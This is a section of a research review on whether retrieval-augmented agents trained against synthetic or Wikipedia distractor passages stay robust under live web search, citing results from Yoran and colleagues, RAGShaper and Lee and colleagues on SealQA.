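### From synthetic noise to live search

The distractors used in training usually come from a language model or a fixed collection. Live search results are more varied, and they depend on the agent's queries, so a bad query can return a page of related errors. Robustness learned in training may not carry over to live search.

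Yoran and colleagues came closest to live search, because they used Google results for both training and testing. But they directed every Google query at Wikipedia, so the model didn't have to deal with advertisements, forums or copied news stories. Training on mixed passages also helped with a different retriever, ColBERTv2, which searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model trained this way scored 57.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 54.4 for the model trained without passages.

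RAGShaper provides some evidence that training on generated distractors can help an agent handle real ones. Its agent trained on invented documents and then did better on benchmarks where it searched ordinary Wikipedia text. The size of the benefit is uncertain because of the problems with its comparison, and Wikipedia is much cleaner than the web.

Lee and colleagues also reported results on SealQA, whose distractors came from web searches. With hard distractors, training with both rewards raised scores modestly, from 33.1 to 36.7 for Qwen3-4B, from 21.1 to 22.8 for DeepSeek and from 37.5 to 42.5 for Qwen3-30B. However, the models read pages supplied with the question rather than searching for their own.

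None of these studies compares a model's closed-book answers with its answers using open web search, both before and after robustness training, so they don't show whether the training reduces harmful flips on the web. The largest model in these training experiments has 33 billion parameters, so it is also unclear how much the methods would help the strongest current models.
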